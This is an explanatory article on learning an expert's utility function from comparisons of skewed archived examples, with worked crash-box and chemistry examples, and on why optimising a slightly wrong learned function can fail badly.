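# Learning utility functions from non-representative samples and correcting them with prior knowledge

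## What does it mean to learn a utility function from examples?

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers. Engineers want such functions because a computer can use them to score many designs and keep the best one. Few people can write down their own utility function, but they can rank examples, and a learning algorithm can then fit a function to the ranking. The computer uses this fitted function in place of the person's judgement, so the quality of the design it picks depends on how closely the two match on the designs it considers during the search.

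A crash box sits behind a car's front bumper and buckles in a collision, absorbing energy and so reducing the forces on the occupants (*Data Publishing in Mechanics and Dynamics*, 2024). An engineer tuning one can change its shape and the thickness of its walls. A crash test or simulation then measures, among other things, the peak force, how far the box collapses and its mass. Improving one of these can worsen another. *Multi-objective Bayesian optimisation with preferences over objectives* (Abdolshah, Shilton and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a simplified car that hits a pole. The car must be rigid enough not to crush its passengers, but not so rigid that the force of the collision injures them. Adding mass to the bumper and hood reduces the intrusion of the frame into the passenger space, but it raises the head injury coefficient, which is computed from the maximum deceleration.

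A design x is one choice of settings, here the shape and thicknesses. Its outcome y is the list of measurements it produces. A black-box function f turns designs into outcomes, so that y = f(x). The engineer can run f but has no formula for it. Running f is slow. *MECHBench* (Olarte Rodríguez, Santoni and colleagues, 2025), a set of test problems from structural mechanics, includes a star-shaped crash box with up to 34 design variables. One simulation of it took about 14 minutes on a single processor core, so testing a hundred designs in a row takes nearly a day.

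A utility function e represents the engineer's preferences by assigning each outcome y a number e(y). The task is to find the design x that maximises e(f(x)). Neither e nor f is available as a formula. Learning about f takes computing time, and learning about e takes the engineer's attention.

*Efficient Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Historical Examples* (Khan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), from a team at the car-parts supplier Continental, adds the assumption that the simulator changes from one project to the next while the expert's utility function stays the same. This makes the split between e and f useful, because an expert can rank stored results from old projects once, and later searches can run without her. Vehicle design is an obvious application, since experience with past structures can speed up work on a new one (*Bayesian Inverse Transfer in Evolutionary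 Multiobjective Optimization*, 2023). The approach depends on the stored examples being a representative sample, which they often are not.

### Why experts compare outcomes

The most direct approach would be to ask the engineer for a formula that trades kilonewtons against millimetres and kilograms. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) notes that decision makers often cannot supply one. Asking for a score on each outcome is easier, but *DT-PBO* (2025) points out that it is hard to say why the taste of a slice of cake should rate a 7 and not an 8. Most people find it much easier to say that they prefer the chocolate cake to the carrot cake. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), raters also need careful training before they share a scale, and even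 then the scale can vary between people, and from day to day for the same person.

The evidence mostly favours comparisons. In experiments on the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) found in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that comparisons were less noisy per answer and typically faster to collect than scores. Each comparison also tends to carry less information, so scores can still work better where people give them reliably. Participants in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) clearly preferred the ranking derived from their own comparisons to the rankings from the other methods, but going through every possible pair took them longer. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) argues for mixing scores and comparisons. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can take less effort than a comparison, and a comparison between what turn out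 to be the two worst items is largely wasted. Comparisons do best at ordering the top contenders once these have emerged, which is useful for someone who wants a single best design.

The expert should compare outcomes, not designs. Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, observe that a customer can sensibly choose between two cars based on speed, power and fuel consumption, but perhaps not based on their abstract design variables. Similarly, the engineer has views about peak force but may have none about the wall thickness 40 mm from the base.

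### From answers to a function

Suppose the archive holds four crash boxes. The figures are invented, and lower is better for all three measurements. The last column shows the engineer's true utility, which nobody can see in practice.

| Crash box | Peak force (kN) | Intrusion (mm) | Mass (kg) | True utility e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 55 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 110 | 35 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| C | 95 | 45 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
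| D | 115 | 50 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Write g for the surrogate utility, the learned function that is to stand in for e. To learn g from comparisons, one needs an assumption about how utility produces answers. The usual one is the logistic model, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952:

P(expert prefers y to y′) = sigmoid(g(y) − g(y′)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

If g equals the true utility, the gap between C and A is 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0, and the engineer chooses C with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73 under the model. For C against D, the gap is 2.8 and the probability is 0.94. If two outcomes are equally good, the probability of choosing either is 0.5. So the engineer sometimes chooses the worse outcome under this model, and does so more often when the two utilities are close.

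Learning uses the formula in reverse, to infer the utility function from the expert's answers. For any candidate function g, the algorithm computes the probability of each answer she gave and multiplies these probabilities together. Better candidates give a higher product. With few examples, many different functions fit about equally well. Khan and colleagues therefore keep a posterior, the probability distribution over candidate functions given the data, and average over it instead of using only the best fit.

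Comparisons can't determine where zero lies on the utility scale, because adding 5 to every utility in the table leaves the gaps between them, and therefore the choice probabilities, unchanged. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) states that when a person compares two stretches of an AI system's behaviour during training, the choice probabilities likewise determine the values only up to an additive constant.

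An engineer who never errs would give the same answers if all her utilities were ten times as large, or if only the gap between C and A grew, so her answers reveal only the order of the utilities. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, conclude, oddly, that an expert who makes logistic errors is more informative than a perfect one. If she picks C over A 73 percent of the time, that frequency measures the gap. But the result requires unlimited data and errors of exactly the logistic form, and a real expert may see each pair only once. How noisy she is also matters. If the utilities are multiplied by ten, the plain formula puts the probability of choosing C over A at 0.99995, which is why Wang and colleagues describe a version with an adjustable factor β in front of the gap. When β is unknown, even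 unlimited answers determine only the relative sizes of the gaps.

Knowing the order of the utilities is enough to pick the best of several known outcomes. The spacing between utilities also matters when outcomes are uncertain and a search has to compare a likely small gain with an unlikely large one. Khan and colleagues simulate an expert who never errs, so in their experiments the expert's answers show only the order, and the spacing comes from modelling assumptions.

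An expert who ranks N examples provides N(N − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is 6 for the table above, 45 for ten examples and 1,225 for fifty. She doesn't have to make each comparison separately, because a good sorting procedure needs only on the order of N log N questions. These totals somewhat overstate how much information the ranking contains. If a consistent expert prefers C to A and A to B, comparing C with B adds nothing to the order, and all 45 comparisons come from the same ten crash boxes.

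### The Pareto front, and why to avoid computing all of it

Multi-objective optimisation, the field that deals with several competing measurements, also has a method that needs no utility function. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every measurement and better on at least one. In the table, C dominates D because it has less force, less intrusion and less mass, so nobody who wants all three low would choose D. None of A, B and C dominates another, since A has the lowest force and mass, B has the least intrusion, and C lies between them. A design is Pareto optimal if no other possible design dominates it, and the outcomes of all such designs form the Pareto front. A standard approach computes a spread of points along the whole front, then lets the expert pick one.

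That is thorough but takes many simulations, since each point on the front requires them and the front is typically a curve with two measurements and a surface with three. Wang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both object that much of this effort goes into solutions the expert eventually discards. If the engineer's comparisons show that she will accept some extra mass to keep the peak force below 100 kN, there is little point in refining light boxes whose peak force reaches 120 kN. A learned utility turns the three measurements into one number, so the search can focus on the part of the front where that number is high. It can also express preferences other than "lower is better", and Lin and colleagues mention a material that should be neither too stiff nor too flexible and a drug whose concentration in the blood should stay near a target.

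An engineer who looks at the entire front may notice an attractive compromise that she had not thought of. A search that makes this saving by following g may never produce that compromise if g is wrong.

### Bayesian optimisation

With a utility function in hand, something still has to choose which designs to simulate. Bayesian optimisation is a common choice when each test is expensive. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, trace its roots to 1964 at the latest, and report that Google's Vizier service, which employs it, has tuned the parameters of more than 70 million problems. The procedure is a loop:

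1. Test a few initial designs and record the results.
2. Fit a probabilistic model that predicts the result of any untested design, together with the uncertainty of the prediction.
3. Score candidate designs with an acquisition function, a formula for how worthwhile it would be to test each one.
4. Test the design with the highest score, add the result to the data and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

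The model in step 2 is usually a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions based on the assumption that similar designs give similar results. For each design, it gives a best guess and a standard deviation, which is small near tested designs and large far from them.

The acquisition function must balance exploitation (testing where predicted utility is high) against exploration (testing where little is known). One widely used acquisition function is expected improvement, which *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) defines as the average amount by which a test should beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose the best crash box tested so far has a utility of 2.0. One candidate has a predicted utility of 2.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has 1.8 with a standard deviation of 1.0.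 If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the expected improvements are about 0.14 and 0.31. The loop tests the second candidate, although its predicted utility is lower, because it has a fair chance of being much better.

This modelling takes computing time, so the method makes sense mainly where a test takes more time or money than the calculation that selects it. This is true of crash simulations and of laboratory experiments in materials science. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* that such experiments can take days or weeks each.

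The crash-box problem involves two learned models that are easy to confuse. One predicts the outcome f(x) of an untested design, and the other, the surrogate utility g, scores outcomes. Lin and colleagues use Gaussian processes for both and ask the expert new questions between rounds of testing. Khan and colleagues learn g in advance and don't update it, so any error in g remains throughout the search.

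### Measuring success

Nobody can check g against a real engineer's utility function, so researchers usually simulate the expert. They write down a formula for e, use it to answer the comparisons, hide it from the learning algorithm, and then compare g with e.

Khan and colleagues make that comparison with Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings. Tau is the number of pairs of items that the rankings order alike, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking through 0 for an unrelated one to 1 for an identical one. In the table the true order is C, A, B, D. If g gives A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs agree and one doesn't, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Tau depends only on order, so the missing zero and scale don't affect it.

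Regret instead measures the utility lost by a choice, which is the true utility of the best possible choice minus that of the choice made. An engineer who follows the order A, C, B, D when choosing among these four boxes will build A, with a utility of 2.0, when she could have had 3.0 from C. Her regret is 1.0. Wang and colleagues report a more lenient variant, simple regret, which is calculated from the best design the search has tested, even if g does not rank that design first.

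The two measures can disagree. If g had given C, A, D, B, one pair would still be in the wrong order and tau would still be 0.67, but the engineer would build C and her regret would be zero.

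## How do stored examples become skewed, and what does the skew do to the learned function?

An engineering archive holds designs that somebody chose to make and then keep, but a search over new designs will visit many that nobody would have kept. Examples form a non-representative sample when they are distributed differently from the cases on which the learned function will be used. Whether a sample is representative therefore depends on the use as well as on the archive. For example, a hundred crash boxes from small hatchbacks can be a good sample for the next hatchback but a poor one for a van.

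### Where the skew comes from

Khan, Dietrich and Wirth (2022) report in *Efficient Utility Function Learning for Multi-Objective Parameter Optimization with Prior Knowledge*, an earlier version of the Continental team's paper, that historical results usually lean towards good ones because people have stored only the final parameters and results. An engineer may try sixty wall thicknesses but archive only the one chosen. The archive is then an outcome-selected sample, which holds only results already judged good. Every example in it comes from someone's attempt to maximise e, the function that the algorithm is supposed to learn.

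Scientific publishing has a similar effect. In *Rolling the dice again*, the chemists Schrier and Norquist observe that the chemistry literature consists largely of successes, and that a model trained on reactions that nearly all succeed can't predict which conditions lead to failure. The review *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* adds that reaction data sets also leave out details such as how chemists purified the reagents or raised the temperature.

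In the archives that Khan and colleagues describe, the design of each past product had also fixed some of the settings in x. This matters only if it narrows the outcomes, because the utility function takes outcomes as its input. If every old car left room for a crash box of exactly 150 mm, the archive may contain nothing like the collapse distances that a 250 mm box would produce. If the room varied from car to car, the archive may cover the range quite well.

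An archive can cover a narrow range of examples even when nobody discards any, because people repeat familiar choices. According to *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, chemists favour familiar conditions, established protocols and reagents they can easily buy. These choices are rational for a chemist who wants a reaction to work, but they leave a learning algorithm with very little variation to learn from.

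Stored examples can also over-represent failures. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?*, an analysis of 66,000 experiments, reports that its data come mainly from difficult reactions, because chemists submitted reactions after their own first attempts had failed. Conditions that work well on routine reactions should therefore look worse in these data than they are.

The judges can be unrepresentative too, because the engineer who ranks the archive may value different things from the customer who drives the car. Khan and colleagues warn that a function learned from old products won't be optimal for every new variant, partly because customers' expectations differ. A wider range of crash boxes wouldn't fix this, because the algorithm would still learn the engineer's utility instead of the customer's. Researchers have studied such mismatches mostly in reward models for AI systems.

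### An experiment on habit

Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, measured how chemists' habits affect a data set of reactions. The team makes crystals by heating metal compounds and an amine, a type of organic molecule that shapes the crystal, in water in a sealed vessel. A reaction counts as a success if it yields a crystal large and regular enough for X-rays to reveal its structure.

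Chemists use a few amines over and over. The published record contains 5,010 structures made with 415 amines, and the 70 most popular amines account for 79 percent of the structures. To test whether popular amines work better, researchers chose 55 amines sold at similar prices, 27 of them popular and 28 rare or absent in the record. They ran 548 reactions, about ten per amine, and chose the acidity and the amount of amine at random. The students who ran and scored the reactions didn't know which amines were popular. At least one reaction succeeded for 17 of the 27 popular amines and for 21 of the 28 others. The unpopular amines did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

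The team's own notebooks showed the same habits. They recorded 557 reactions that three students ran over three years, almost all at pH 8, the value used in an earlier publication. The random reactions succeeded over a wide range of pH, though more often at higher values.

Jia and colleagues then trained some classifiers on the notebook reactions and others on the random ones to predict whether a reaction would succeed. They cut both sets down to the same 37 amines, so that any difference between the classifiers had to come from the choice of reaction conditions. To test the classifiers, they ran 110 new random reactions with 11 amines that appeared in neither set, and 41 of the reactions succeeded.

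| | Human-chosen training data | Random training data |
|---|---|---|
| Training reactions | 467 | 370 |
| Accuracy of the best of seven methods | 69% | 79% |
| Successes it found, out of 41 | 19 | 35 |
| Failures it predicted would succeed, out of 69 | 12 | 17 |
| Average accuracy of the seven methods | 54% | 60% |

Always predicting failure would have been right 63 percent of the time, so training on three years of notebooks improved accuracy very little. The classifier also predicted failure too often, missing more than half of the reactions that worked.

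However, the supplement by Jia and colleagues, which gives the results for every method, shows that random data gave higher accuracy in only four of the seven comparisons that held the method fixed. The test reactions were also random, so the random training set resembled the test set by construction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training examples should match the cases of interest, but weaker evidence that randomness itself helps. Schrier and Norquist consider random reactions better than relying on human choices, but not the best way to build a data set.

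In a further round, the team tested reactions that one model expected to succeed and the other expected to fail. For two amines, both models proposed such reactions, and the model trained on human choices did somewhat better, with 16 successes out of 20 against 12 out of 20 for the model trained on random data. For each of six other amines, only the model trained on random data proposed such reactions, and at least one of them worked, so the model trained on human choices had missed working reactions for all six.

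The notebooks included failures, so this experiment gives no evidence about archives that keep only successes. When Khan and colleagues simulated such archives, the learned utility functions usually got worse.

### Skewed samples are not mistaken answers

The students who always worked at pH 8 may have recorded every result correctly, but their sample is still skewed. The same is true of an engineer who correctly ranks ten successful crash boxes. When a tired engineer ranks ten randomly chosen boxes, the sample is fine but some of her answers are wrong.

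Random slips average out as she gives more answers, but other mistakes don't. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a judge with limited attention and distinguishes two reasons why her choices between two options might split about evenly. The options may be nearly equal in value, or one may be much better but the difference takes effort to notice, such as a hairline crack in one of two crash boxes. Under the logistic model, both cases imply a small gap in utility, and repeating the comparison under the same conditions only produces the same even split.

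The two problems can also combine, if errors in the answers affect which examples are kept. Suppose the engineer scores outcomes, her score is the true utility plus an error of −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability, and the archive keeps only scores of 2 or more. An outcome with a utility of 1 is kept only when the error is +1, so its average stored score is 2. An outcome with a utility of 2 is kept when its score is 2 or 3, so its average is 2.5. The true gap of 1 has shrunk to 0.5, and collecting more data this way won't restore it. If the archive had instead selected on the measured outcome, such as by keeping every box with a peak force below 100 kN, the errors in the stored scores would still average zero.

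In the simpler case, which statisticians call covariate shift, the examples are distributed differently from the cases of interest, but the relationship between an outcome and the expert's answer is the same in both. An archive of successes fits this description if the engineer ranks the stored outcomes afresh and the errors in her new ranking are unrelated to why the outcomes were kept.

### When skew costs only precision

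Under covariate shift, the effect of the skew depends on the family of functions (for instance, all weighted sums of the measurements) from which the algorithm picks its surrogate utility g. If the family contains the expert's true utility function e, a skewed sample does little harm.

*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives the reason. At any single input, the true function gives the observed answers the highest expected log-probability of all candidate functions, because it gives the correct probabilities. This holds at every input separately, so it also holds for any average over inputs. A skewed sample changes how often each input occurs, but the true function still has the highest average expected log-probability.

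Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, work out the price. They study maximum likelihood, which means picking the candidate that makes the observed answers most probable, as in the crash-box example earlier. With enough examples, the excess loss on the cases of interest is at most proportional to

trace(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n,

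up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of examples. The matrices I_S and I_T are the Fisher information, a measure of how much an example tells about each parameter of the function, for examples drawn from the archive and from the cases of interest respectively. They also prove that no other algorithm can do better in general, apart from a constant factor, so nothing is gained by correcting for the skew.

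For example, suppose the function is a straight line that passes through a known point and has an unknown slope. The archive is spread evenly up to 0.1 on either side of that point, and the search will range evenly up to 1 on either side. The trace is then the ratio of the average squared distances from the point, which is 100, so the engineer would need a hundred times as many examples as she would with a sample that matched the search. The estimate would still converge on the right slope as she added examples. If all the examples sat exactly on the known point, however, I_S would be zero, and she could not learn the slope from the archive at all.

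The result also applies to comparisons. Logistic regression is one of the cases Ge and colleagues work through, and the logistic choice model has the same form when g is a weighted sum of the measurements, with the difference between the two outcomes' measurements as its input.

The guarantee requires a model family that contains the true function. Ge and colleagues think this is increasingly realistic, because large modern models can approximate almost any function. Khan and colleagues assume that the family doesn't contain the true utility function. In their experience, experts can usually describe only a simplified version of what they want, while their actual judgements take account of dependencies and exceptions. A more flexible family would need many more examples, and Khan and colleagues have perhaps ten or thirty. Flexibility also doesn't fully remove the effect of skew. Ge and colleagues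 cite a proof by Ma and colleagues (2023) that plain fitting is suboptimal under covariate shift for one broad class of flexible models, even when that class contains the true function.

### When the family is wrong

A family of functions is misspecified if it does not contain the true function. Its members can then only approximate the true function, and which one fits best depends on where the examples lie.

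The derivation is simplest when the expert gives scores. Let p(y) be the density of examples at outcome y, and let g_w be the candidate function with parameter w. With unlimited data, least squares selects the w that minimises

L(w) = ∫ p(y) · (e(y) − g_w(y))² dy.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to w is zero:

∫ p(y) · (e(y) − g_w(y)) · (∂g_w(y)/∂w) dy = 0.

If some w makes g_w equal to e, the error e(y) − g_w(y) is zero at every y, so this w solves the equation for any p. Otherwise, errors remain for every w, and a solution must make them cancel out on average. The density p determines how much each error counts, so changing p generally changes which w makes them cancel.

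Take an engineer who wants more energy absorption y, on a scale from 0 to 1, but gains nothing beyond 0.5. Her utility is e(y) = 2·min(0.5, y), which rises with a slope of 2 and then goes flat. An algorithm that knows only straight lines will fit the following slopes to her scores, even if it has unlimited examples and she makes no errors:

| Examples spread evenly over | Slope of the best line |
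|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 |

Each line is the best fit for its sample. The last line comes from an archive of boxes that all absorb enough energy, and it assigns no value to energy absorption.

*Models as Approximations II* (2016) states that the slope fitted by least squares depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true function is nonlinear. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) points out that even the "true" slope, the one that unlimited data would give, then changes with the distribution. Two teams with different archives could report different weights for energy absorption without either making a calculation error. Maximum likelihood behaves the same way. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) credits the statistician Shimodaira with showing in 2000 that a misspecified fit comes as close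 as possible to the truth under the training distribution, but can be far from the best model for the cases of interest.

Checking the fit on the archive doesn't reveal the problem, since the line can fit perfectly there, as it does in the last row of the table. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) explains that a wrong model is more likely to look right over a narrow range, because approximations work better there. If there is only one measurement, an engineer could at least notice that the archive stops at 0.5. But when there are many, two samples can differ in which combinations of values they contain, and summaries of each measurement on its own will hardly show this.

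### The same thing with comparisons

When the data are comparisons, the learned function depends on how often each pair appears. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting the logistic model amounts to minimising the average mismatch between the true choice probabilities and the fitted ones. This average weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data, so pairs that never occur have no weight.

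Suppose nine of ten stored crash boxes are successes and one is a failure. Then 36 of the 45 pairs contain two successes, and the other nine contain a success and the failure. If all ten are successes, the comparisons contain no information about what separates a success from a failure, and the algorithm learns only what makes one good box slightly better than another.

In an example from Xing, the option that ranks first depends on how often each pair is compared. Options A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Judges notice the difference between B and C more easily than the other differences, so they prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, A to C 60 percent, and B to C 88 percent. The majority is right about every pair, but no set of three utilities reproduces these percentages under the logistic model, so the model is misspecified. When all pairs occur equally often, the best fit ranks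 B above A. If judges compared A with B ten times as often as each other pair, the best fit would rank A first. Xing finds signs of this kind of inconsistency, beyond what chance would explain, in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare AI chatbots' answers.

More data of the same kind doesn't fix the problem. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choice probabilities that no utility function could reproduce, and trained a small neural network on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons. With more data, the network's distance from the best available compromise fell from 0.25 to 0.07, but its average error in the choice probabilities fell only from 0.10 to 0.07. In a matching simulation where the logistic model was correct, this error fell from 0.07 to 0.03. The error that remains in the first simulation is the gap between the compromise and the truth. An engineer who checked only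 whether her estimates were stable might trust them more as the data grew, despite this remaining error.

### Where there are no examples

Some regions of outcomes have no examples. There, the function family and the prior determine the value of g. The prior is the probability that the algorithm assigns to each candidate function before it sees any data. A straight line continues at the slope fitted to the archive, while a Gaussian process typically drifts back towards the mean set by its prior. Both can fit every stored example and still give very different values for a design outside the archive.

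Pukdee and colleagues define a quantity, connectivity, that detects this situation. It is the lowest possible ratio, for any two candidate functions in the family, of how much they disagree on the compared pairs to how much they disagree on the cases of interest. If two candidates agree on every compared pair but disagree on the cases of interest, connectivity is zero, and more comparisons of those pairs cannot settle which candidate is right. For weighted sums, connectivity is low when some measurement, or some combination of measurements, barely varies within the compared pairs, as with pH in a laboratory that always works at pH 8.

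In their simulations, Pukdee and colleagues varied how strongly the sampling favoured high-scoring or low-scoring alternatives. An extreme preference for either lowered the connectivity, and low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy. High connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, partly because alternatives close in value remain hard to order.

The prior can have large unintended effects. Khan and colleagues give an example from their family of functions, in which each measurement has a lower bound where its utility starts to rise and an upper bound where it stops. Giving both bounds the same prior pulls them towards each other, although the choice looks neutral, and makes the function unreasonably steep when data are scarce. They recommend setting these bounds in advance instead of learning them.

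*Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* states that models trained on biased reaction data make confident, wrong predictions about unfamiliar molecules, and that standard methods, including Gaussian processes, can't identify when missing examples have made a prediction unreliable. This is too sweeping for Gaussian processes, whose error bars do widen away from the data. But how quickly they widen depends on how smooth the model assumes the function to be, and an archive of near-identical successes offers little basis for choosing that assumption. The error bars on a misspecified straight line cover uncertainty about the slope but not the possibility that the function isn't a line.

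### Three successful crash boxes

A small example shows these effects together. Let y1 be the energy a crash box absorbs and y2 its lightness, both on a scale from 0 to 1 with higher being better. The engineer needs an absorption of 0.5, has no use for more, and cares a little about lightness:

e(y) = 2·min(0.5, y1) + 0.1·y2.

The archive holds three boxes, all of them successes.

| Crash box | Absorption y1 | Lightness y2 | True utility |
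|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.02 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.08 |

She ranks them correctly as C, B, A. The algorithm looks for a weighted sum of the two measurements that gives this order. The weight on y2 must be positive, and it can be set to 1 because a ranking doesn't fix the scale. This leaves g(y) = w1·y1 + y2, with w1 to be learned.

For C to beat B, 0.7·w1 + 0.8 must exceed 0.9·w1 + 0.5, which means w1 is below 1.5. For B to beat A, 0.9·w1 + 0.5 must exceed 0.6·w1 + 0.2, which means w1 is above −1. Every value between −1 and 1.5 reproduces her ranking. Some of these values are negative, so judging from the archive alone, absorbing energy could even be a fault.

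Suppose the algorithm, with no other information, takes the midpoint, 0.25. The search then finds a new design, D, which is extremely light and absorbs almost nothing, with y1 = 0.1 and y2 = 1.0. The learned function scores D at 0.25 × 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.025 and box C, the best in the archive, at 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.8 = 0.975. The algorithm therefore picks D, even though D's true utility is 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.30, compared with 1.08 for C.

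D beats C for every w1 below 1/3, slightly more than half of the permitted range, so the midpoint isn't an especially unlucky choice. Below the threshold of 0.5, where D lies, a unit of absorption is actually worth 20 times as much as a unit of lightness, so the right weight there is w1 = 20. The engineer's correct answers ruled out that value because only lightness matters among boxes that all absorb enough energy.

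Adding another success skews the learned function further. Let box E have an absorption of 0.95 and a lightness of 0.75, for a true utility of 1.075, which puts it between B and C. For C to beat E, w1 must now be below 0.2. Every function that still fits the ranking places D above all four stored boxes, so averaging over the posterior also favors D. With a hundred more successes, w1 would approach zero, and the algorithm would infer with near certainty that energy absorption is irrelevant in a crash box. Every box in the archive absorbs enough energy, so the engineer never rejects one for absorbing too little. The algorithm would need a stored failure, or information from her about the threshold, to account for what she would lose by building D.

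## Why can a small error in the learned function ruin the result of optimisation?

A common way to test a learned function is to average its errors over random designs. But a search returns the design with the highest score, not a random one, and a design can score highest either because it is good or because the surrogate utility g overrates it. The more designs the search compares, the more likely it is to find an overrated one.

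Suppose 1,000 designs are equally likely to appear in a test, with true utilities from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and g is exact for 999 of them but scores the worst design slightly above the best. The average error is then about 0.001. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs are in the wrong order, the ones that include the worst design, so Kendall's tau is 0.996. The search still returns the worst design, and the regret is 1, the largest possible. An engineer who checks g on 50 random designs has a 95 percent chance of finding no error.

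A single overrated design can spoil the result, but an error in the other direction does far less damage. If g were exact for 999 designs but gave the best one the lowest score, the average error and tau would be the same, but the search would return the second-best design. Even underrating many good designs is harmless if one of them keeps its high score.

### The optimiser's curse

Less extreme errors can also cause trouble. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that choosing the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero. In the paper's example, three alternatives all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks it expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The alternative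 with the highest estimate usually ranks first partly because its error is positive. The effect grows with the number of alternatives, and the highest estimate averages about 1.5 for ten, 2.0 for thirty and 3.2 for a thousand.

The effect shrinks when the alternatives differ in true value, though more slowly than the original article reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader noticed an error in their simulation. The correction raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values one standard deviation apart.

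| Gap between true values (standard deviations) | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment is not the same as regret, which is always zero in the first row because all three alternatives are equally good. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who had worked on the same problem independently, stresses that the curse is the over-optimistic estimate, not necessarily a bad decision.

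The decision suffers when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose g gives a well-documented crash box its true utility of 1. Ten boxes unlike anything in the archive have a true utility of 0, and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Every score is unbiased, but the chance that at least one of the ten exceeds 1 is 1 − 0.841¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, so the search picks a worthless box about four times in five. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that adjusts the estimates before anyone compares them. Some later methods go further and use deliberately pessimistic estimates.

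Choosing from more candidates can make the result worse. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) tests how well a learned model can be used to pick the best of several controllers for simulated robots. When the number of candidates rose from 8 to 32, regret fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001 on a running task but rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on a walking task. The candidate sets overlapped heavily, so these figures describe one collection of controllers, not robot tasks in general.

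The curse also makes g unreliable for evaluating the design it was used to choose. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the assignment of refugees to places where they might find work. No assignment rule could beat random assignment in the simulation, yet evaluating rules with a model estimated from data showed gains of around 60 percent. Of 55 sampled papers from the journal *Management Science*, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation. Splitting the sample, using randomised data and having the right family of functions did not prevent the false gains, even in combination. To find out how good the chosen crash box is, an engineer should therefore ask the expert about that box instead of relying on g's estimate. Khan and colleagues likewise want a person to validate the final design.

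### When is a sample safe?

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines when a low average error on the training examples guarantees a good result. The setting is reinforcement learning, where an agent uses a policy, a rule for choosing actions, in a series of states, and a reward function scores each action. Picking one design is the simplest case, with a single state, one action per design, and a reward equal to the true utility of the design's outcome.

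Let p be the distribution of the training examples, so that p(x) is the probability of design x in the sample. Fix an error tolerance ε and a regret limit L, both as fractions of the full range. Fluri and colleagues call p safe if the regret is below L for every learned function and every policy that meet two conditions:

1. The average error of the learned function under p is at most ε.
2. The policy is optimal according to the learned function.

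The distribution is unsafe if even one function meets the first condition and leads to a regret of L or more, regardless of how the algorithm learns or searches.

Theorem 3.1 shows that if p gives every action in every state a positive probability, then for any regret limit above zero there is an error tolerance small enough to make p safe. Even large errors on rare designs add to the average error, so pushing the average towards zero pushes every error towards zero, until the learned function and the true one agree closely enough about what is best.

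Proposition 3.2 gives a tolerance that is small enough:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of J / range of R) · min p · L.

Here R is the true reward, J is the expected total reward of a policy, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. The term min p is the probability of the least likely state and action in the sample. With a single state, the total reward is the reward of one design repeated and discounted, so the factors with γ and the ranges cancel. That leaves

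ε < 0.707 · min p · L.

If the rarest design has a probability of 0.0001 and the engineer accepts a regret of 0.1, the average error must be below about 0.000007 of the range. She could hardly verify this, because an archive of fifty examples has only a 0.5 percent chance of containing the rarest design.

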